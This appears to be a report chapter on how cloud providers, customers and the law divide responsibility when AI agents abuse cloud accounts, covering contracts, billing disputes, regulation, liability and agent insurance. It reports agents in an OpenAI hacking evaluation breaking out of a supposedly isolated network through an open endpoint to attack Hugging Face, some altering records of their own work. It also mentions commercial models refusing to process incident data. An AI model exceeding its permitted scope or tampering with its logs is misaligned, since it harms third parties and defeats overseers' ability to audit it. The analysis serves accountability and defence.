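An agent can still act alone where a mistake is easy to reverse, for example by disabling one key or isolating one test machine. A company can also use agents to read the logs while people decide what to shut down, as Hugging Face did. After commercial models refused to process its attack data, Hugging Face used a model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. It advised other companies to prepare a capable model on their own machines before an incident.

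## How responsibility is divided between provider and customer

The customer is usually responsible for carrying out a repair plan, even if the provider noticed the attack first. Each large provider publishes a shared responsibility model, which lists the provider's security duties and the customer's. These models divide up routine maintenance fairly clearly, but they give much less guidance for cases where an AI agent has run up a huge bill or attacked a stranger from a customer's account.

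### What the models cover

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, network and hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. A customer who rents a virtual machine manages its operating system, applications and firewall settings. With a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer mainly manages data, encryption and permissions.

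Some duties need work from both sides. According to AWS's *Shared responsibility*, AWS develops patches for its managed database service, but the customer may have to choose a maintenance window or schedule a restart. The flaw remains for as long as the customer postpones a required restart.

Microsoft says customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints (such as laptops), accounts and access management. For AI services, Microsoft secures the infrastructure, model hosting and the platform's own safeguards, while customers have to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This is difficult because nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions planted in the material it reads.

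Google Cloud argues that shared responsibility doesn't help customers enough and calls its own approach "shared fate". Under this approach, Google supplies secure templates, recommended settings and access to insurance, but customers remain responsible for their data and access policies. Google also admits that responsibilities during an incident "aren't easily defined".

*Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies AWS's usual division of responsibility to hosted agents: AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, and the customer for security "in" the cloud. An agent that exceeds its task would probably be the customer's responsibility, since the customer chose its instructions and permissions.

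The table applies these models to the duties that matter most for abuse by agents. The published texts don't cover every combination, so several entries are inferences from how the services work.

| Duty | Virtual machine | Container on a customer's machine | Serverless function | Sandbox | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Provider | Provider between customers, customer between its own containers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
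| Patching | Customer, for everything inside the machine | Customer | Provider for the system, customer for its code | Provider for the system, customer for what it installs | Provider for the platform, customer for the agent's code |
| Identities | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Logging | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Detection | Mainly customer | Mainly customer | Both | Both | Both |
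| Outgoing traffic | Customer | Customer | Provider, unless the customer connects its own network | Customer, through the provider's settings | Customer, through the provider's settings |
| Response | Customer | Customer | Customer for its code, provider for the platform | Customer for its code, provider for the platform | Customer for the agent, provider for the platform |

Saying that both the provider and the customer are responsible hides some large gaps. The provider logs changes to the account, but the customer has to turn on most other logs. For incident response, AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the model service and customers responsible for those on their side. Misuse of a stolen key falls on the customer's side, since the key is working as designed.

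### Ability, promises and payment

Shared responsibility models don't distinguish between who can prevent a harm, who has promised to prevent it, and who pays if it happens. If a thief uses a stolen key to order 200 GPU machines, the customer could have prevented this by protecting the key, and the provider could have prevented it by refusing the unusual order. But only the customer promised to prevent it, and the customer is billed for the machines.

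The AWS Customer Agreement (2026) makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but does not guarantee that the content will be secure.

Providers give themselves broad powers to stop abuse, but customers and outsiders can't make providers use them. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) forbids customers from violating the security of any other computer or network. Under it, AWS "may" investigate violations and disable access. The Customer Agreement also lets AWS suspend an account immediately, on giving notice, if AWS reasonably decides that it endangers a third party or could be fraudulent.

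Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) is more cautious about suspending customers. It bans cryptocurrency mining and denial-of-service attacks, but except in an emergency, Modal must give a customer notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending them. This protects honest customers from a mistaken suspension like Railway's, but the notice also warns an abuser if Modal is slow to recognise an emergency.

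The payment terms favour the provider. AWS may waive charges that build up after it suspends an account, but it doesn't have to. It can charge interest of up to 1.5% a month on late payments, which comes to as much as $4,500 a month on a $300,000 mining bill.

AWS's and the customer's liability for damages is capped at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. A company that normally spends $500 a month on virtual machines could therefore recover at most $6,000 if a fault at AWS harmed it, unless the law overrides the cap. The cap doesn't apply to charges for using AWS, so the company could owe $256,000 if thieves ran 200 GPU machines in its account over a weekend.

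### Getting a bill reduced

Customers can dispute charges, and AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* directs them to the company's support staff. But the agreement gives them no general right to a refund after a theft, so refunds are largely at the provider's discretion.

Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a company that incurred those charges within 48 hours and said the bill would bankrupt it. A Google representative cited the shared responsibility model and indicated that the charges would probably stand. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google reimbursed two other victims after the article about them appeared, but kept its policy of automatically raising customers' spending limits. Two cases are too few to show whether publicity led to the refunds, so it is unclear whether customers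 without press coverage would be reimbursed.

Teams at the same provider may also disagree about whether abuse took place. In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a small Polish taxi dispatch company describes more than a million requests in 90 minutes. The company says Google's abuse team flagged its project, while the billing review found "no evidence of abuse". This is only the customer's side of the dispute.

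In another case, the customer's key never left Google's systems. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reports that a customer, Davies, had published a small service with Google's AI Studio months before the attack. The attacker found the service's public address and sent requests, and Google's proxy signed each one with the key stored in the container. A budget alert arrived the next morning, after A$10,000 of charges, and another A$15,000 followed while Davies was talking to support.

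Davies had made the service public, but Google had more control over what happened next. Davies found nine safety features, all off by default, that could have prevented the loss. Google had also moved the account up from a tier with a $2,000 limit without telling Davies.

Google has since added a stronger control, monthly spend caps that pause new use of a service without deleting anything, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). The caps cover the Gemini API, Google's agent platform and its serverless products, but not virtual machines, so they wouldn't stop cryptocurrency mining on GPU virtual machines. Customers still pay for any use between reaching the cap and the pause. At the rate in the taxi company's case, a ten-minute delay would cost about $1,550.

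One argument for leaving some of the cost with customers is that they would have less reason to protect their keys if providers refunded every theft. A few would probably also blame a thief for their own expensive experiments. But customers can't guard against a provider raising their limit without notice.

### Google's cover for undetected mining

Google has agreed to bear part of the loss from unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers can claim up to $1 million in credits in any 12-month period if Google fails to detect miners running on their virtual machines.

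To qualify, a customer has to follow Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*. These include:

- paying for the Premium or Enterprise tier of Google's security dashboard across the whole organisation
- running Google's log-based detector and its memory scanner on every project
- turning on DNS logging
- naming security contacts and watching their inbox continuously
- giving security staff the permissions they need to respond.

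The cover applies only to Linux virtual machines that the memory scanner supports. It excludes Windows machines, Confidential VMs, Google's container service and serverless functions. It also doesn't cover stolen access to AI models, although such theft has led to some of the largest bills.

Google stops covering the charges once it notifies the customer. Suppose 20 GPU machines that together cost $400 an hour start mining at 6 pm on Friday, Google raises a finding at 9 pm, and nobody reads it until 10 am on Monday. Google would credit $1,200 for the first three hours, and the customer would pay the remaining $24,400.

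An early warning, such as one about a service account key leaked on GitHub, also counts as notification. If the warning appears before the mining starts, the customer may get no credit, even if Google never detects the miner.

The deadline is just as restrictive. Customers must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, not of its discovery. If mining begins on 1 March, the deadline passes before the customer receives the March bill. A customer who discovers a throttled miner after it has run for months can no longer claim.

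The terms also exclude mining "initiated by the customer", without specifying whether that includes mining by the customer's own AI agent. A company in the position of ROME's developers would have to argue that it had neither authorised nor intended its agent's actions.

Even so, the programme gives Google a financial reason to detect miners quickly. It works because investigators can usually agree on whether a program was mining and what the machines cost. Similar terms would be much harder to write for data theft, where the damage doesn't appear on a cloud bill.

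### Responsibility for the open endpoint on Modal

The July intrusion at Hugging Face involved four parties with different answers to the three questions:

| Party | What it could have done | Relevant promise | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped the evaluation in June | No published agreement with Modal's customer | Its own investigation and repairs |
| Modal's customer | Required a credential or restricted outgoing traffic | Under Modal's standard terms, not to let third parties directly use the service | Not public |
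| Modal | Perhaps questioned or limited the open endpoint | To protect customers' data and provide the service it documents | Not public |
| Hugging Face | Paged its staff on the Saturday | None concerning the endpoint | Rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure |

Modal maintains that its isolation held and that the customer chose to allow public access without a credential. Its position is strong on the published facts, because the customer knew what the application was for and could easily have kept the agents out by requiring a credential.

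The customer may also have broken its contract, since Modal's standard agreement forbids giving third parties direct access to the service. But the customer could argue that visitors used its application, and that Modal offers a setting for this kind of public traffic.

Critics of the shared responsibility model point out that providers choose the defaults and most customers leave them alone. Two changes by Google support this. The company stopped automatically granting the editor role in new organisations, and on 19 June 2026 its Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys. Each change prevented thousands of customers from making the same mistake. The argument is weaker against Modal because its default was closed until the customer opened it.

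A better reason to expect more from Modal is that it can compare thousands of customers' applications, while each customer sees only its own. Modal could have noticed how unusual the agents' traffic was for a code-testing service, much as AWS connected the November 2025 mining attacks across several accounts.

Providers have three main replies, and each is stronger against some kinds of monitoring than others:

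- **Privacy.** The contracts' limits on access to content are a good reason not to read customers' code. They don't prevent a provider from checking whether an endpoint requires a credential.
- **Cost.** A team that investigates unusual traffic day and night is expensive, and customers eventually pay for it. An automatic warning about a risky setting costs very little.
- **False positives.** Programming courses and coding contests also run strangers' code. Shutting them down by mistake would do real harm, whereas asking the customer to confirm a setting would take a minute.

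Modal advises customers to restrict outgoing traffic, but it could also block this traffic by default whenever a sandbox accepts code without requiring a credential. Customers who need outgoing traffic could list the permitted destinations. Modal would not have to inspect any code to do this.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler treats the case as a contracting and supply-chain risk. It advises companies to ask cloud and sandbox vendors whether they must notify a customer affected by an incident elsewhere on a shared platform. A contract clause requiring this notice could help Modal's other customers, but not a company that had no contract with Modal.

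### Strangers attacked from a customer's account

The target of an attack can send the provider an abuse report. AWS's Trust & Safety team handles these reports, but the company's acceptable use policy gives the person reporting no right to have the attack stopped.

The target can also sue for damages, but it may never identify the intruder. It could instead sue the customer for negligently leaving an application open. A claim against the provider would be harder, because courts in many countries hesitate to hold a business liable for a stranger's wrongdoing. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

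If someone sues AWS over what happened in a customer's account, the Customer Agreement requires the customer to cover AWS's losses, including reasonable legal fees. The 12-month damages cap doesn't limit this obligation. A small company with a stolen key could end up paying for its own lawyers and AWS's. Modal's standard agreement is narrower, covering only certain claims about the customer's data.

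One way US courts have assessed negligence comes from a 1947 case about a loose barge. A precaution is worth taking if

$$B < P \times L$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an open endpoint has a 0.1% chance of causing a stranger a $500,000 loss. (The numbers are invented.) The expected loss is $500, so a customer who could add a login for $100 should do so. A provider shouldn't pay an expert $2,000 to review every such endpoint, but it should send an automatic warning that costs $1.

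Nobody has good figures for P, but it is probably rising, because agents can search for open endpoints continuously and use what they find immediately. As P rises, courts may expect precautions that would once have seemed excessive.

### What the law requires of providers

Legislation fills some of the gaps that contracts leave, but most of it concerns the provider's own service.

| Place | Security | Incident reports | Action on notice |
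|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The NIS2 Directive requires measures in proportion to the risk | Early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month | The Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept notices of illegal content and process them diligently |
| UK | The 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations require similar measures | Notice to the regulator within 72 hours | A host that knows of unlawful activity can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act quickly |
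| US | No general federal statute, but sector rules and action against unfair or deceptive practices | Different rules for listed companies, critical infrastructure and personal data | No general duty to act on reports of attacks |

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers through each member state's own law. A provider must report incidents that significantly affect its service, and one test in a 2024 EU regulation is a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. If an intruder uses one customer's application, but isolation between customers holds and everyone else's service continues, the incident may not meet any of the tests. The provider might then not have to report it, even if the intruder has done serious damage to another company.

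The UK rules are similarly limited to incidents with a substantial impact on the provider's service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, set a 24-hour deadline for the first notice and extended the rules to large data centres and managed IT companies.

US incident-reporting rules depend on who suffered the incident. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State laws require notice when thieves take certain personal data. A 2022 federal law will require critical-infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect. None of these rules gives the target of an attack a general right to make a cloud provider shut an account.

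The EU comes closest to such a right. Under EU law, a host that receives a precise notice of illegal content and fails to act promptly can lose its protection from liability. This rule clearly covers a fake login page, but it is less clear that a port scan or an agent's stream of requests counts as "content". The same law forbids governments to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor their customers, so a provider can wait for a complaint. A provider that investigates voluntarily and in good faith doesn't lose its protection just for doing so.

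An agent can finish its attack before anyone writes a notice, so rules that rely on notices are more useful against long-running abuse, such as a phishing site or a control server.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

An AI agent can't be sued or pay damages, so a court has to find a person or company behind it. In a small 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about a fare, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot itself was responsible. The ruling is a sensible guide for companies that use agents to serve their customers, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer against its operator's wishes.

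Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases because the main computer-crime laws in the US and UK generally require someone to have intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI set up a hacking test in what it believed was an isolated network and did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would be easier to argue because it would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care after its warnings in May and June.

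At least one company both developed and ran the agents in that case. More often, one company supplies the model, another builds the agent, a customer gives it a task, and a cloud provider runs it. Each can blame the others: the customer for a vague instruction, the agent's builder for giving it excessive permissions, or the model company for the model's poor judgement.

New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under them for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use them to recover its repair costs. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

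The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and legal discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit hands over evidence, among the unresolved questions. Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators and courts to ask which system acted, under whose authority, and with what permissions. If a company never recorded its agents' prompts and tool calls, both the company and anyone trying to prove a claim against it will struggle to answer.

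### What insurance could add

Insurance can pay for losses before a court has decided who was at fault, and it can reward customers who take precautions. Google's Risk Protection Program, which is still in preview, lets customers share their cloud security data with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to get a quote. An insurer could charge less if a customer restricts outgoing traffic or sets low quotas, which would give customers a reason to change defaults they now ignore.

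*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more automatic arrangement. The paper notes that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally cap liability at 12 months of fees, and that a user may have to get evidence from the company it is claiming against.

In this system, a company that offers an agent makes specific promises, such as that the agent will email only people on an approved list. The company deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out funds according to fixed rules. Software records each of the agent's tool calls and gives the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so that nobody can secretly change it. A user who suspects a broken promise pays a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier checks the record, and the contract pays the user if the claim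 is correct. If the company doesn't produce a matching record within three days, the user wins automatically.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. After the team changed the agents' software to record permissions more clearly, the detection rate rose to 79.8%, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 runs contained a violation and users challenged every run, they would receive about 8 deserved payouts and 73 undeserved ones. They would lose their bonds on the other claims, which should discourage them from challenging every run.

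The system can check only precise rules. It could enforce a ban on emailing strangers, but not a promise to use good judgement. It also works only if the agent can't tamper with the recording software, and some of the agents in the July attack altered the records of their own work.

Its largest gap is that only people registered for a session can claim. Modal's customer and Hugging Face were not users of OpenAI's agents, so neither could have claimed. Ordinary liability insurance could cover strangers, as car insurance does, if lawmakers or cloud providers required operators of powerful agents to buy it. But insurers would need reliable loss figures to set a price. They would also need to prepare for many claims at once, since hundreds of customers may run agents on the same model, and those agents may find the same flaw at about the same time.
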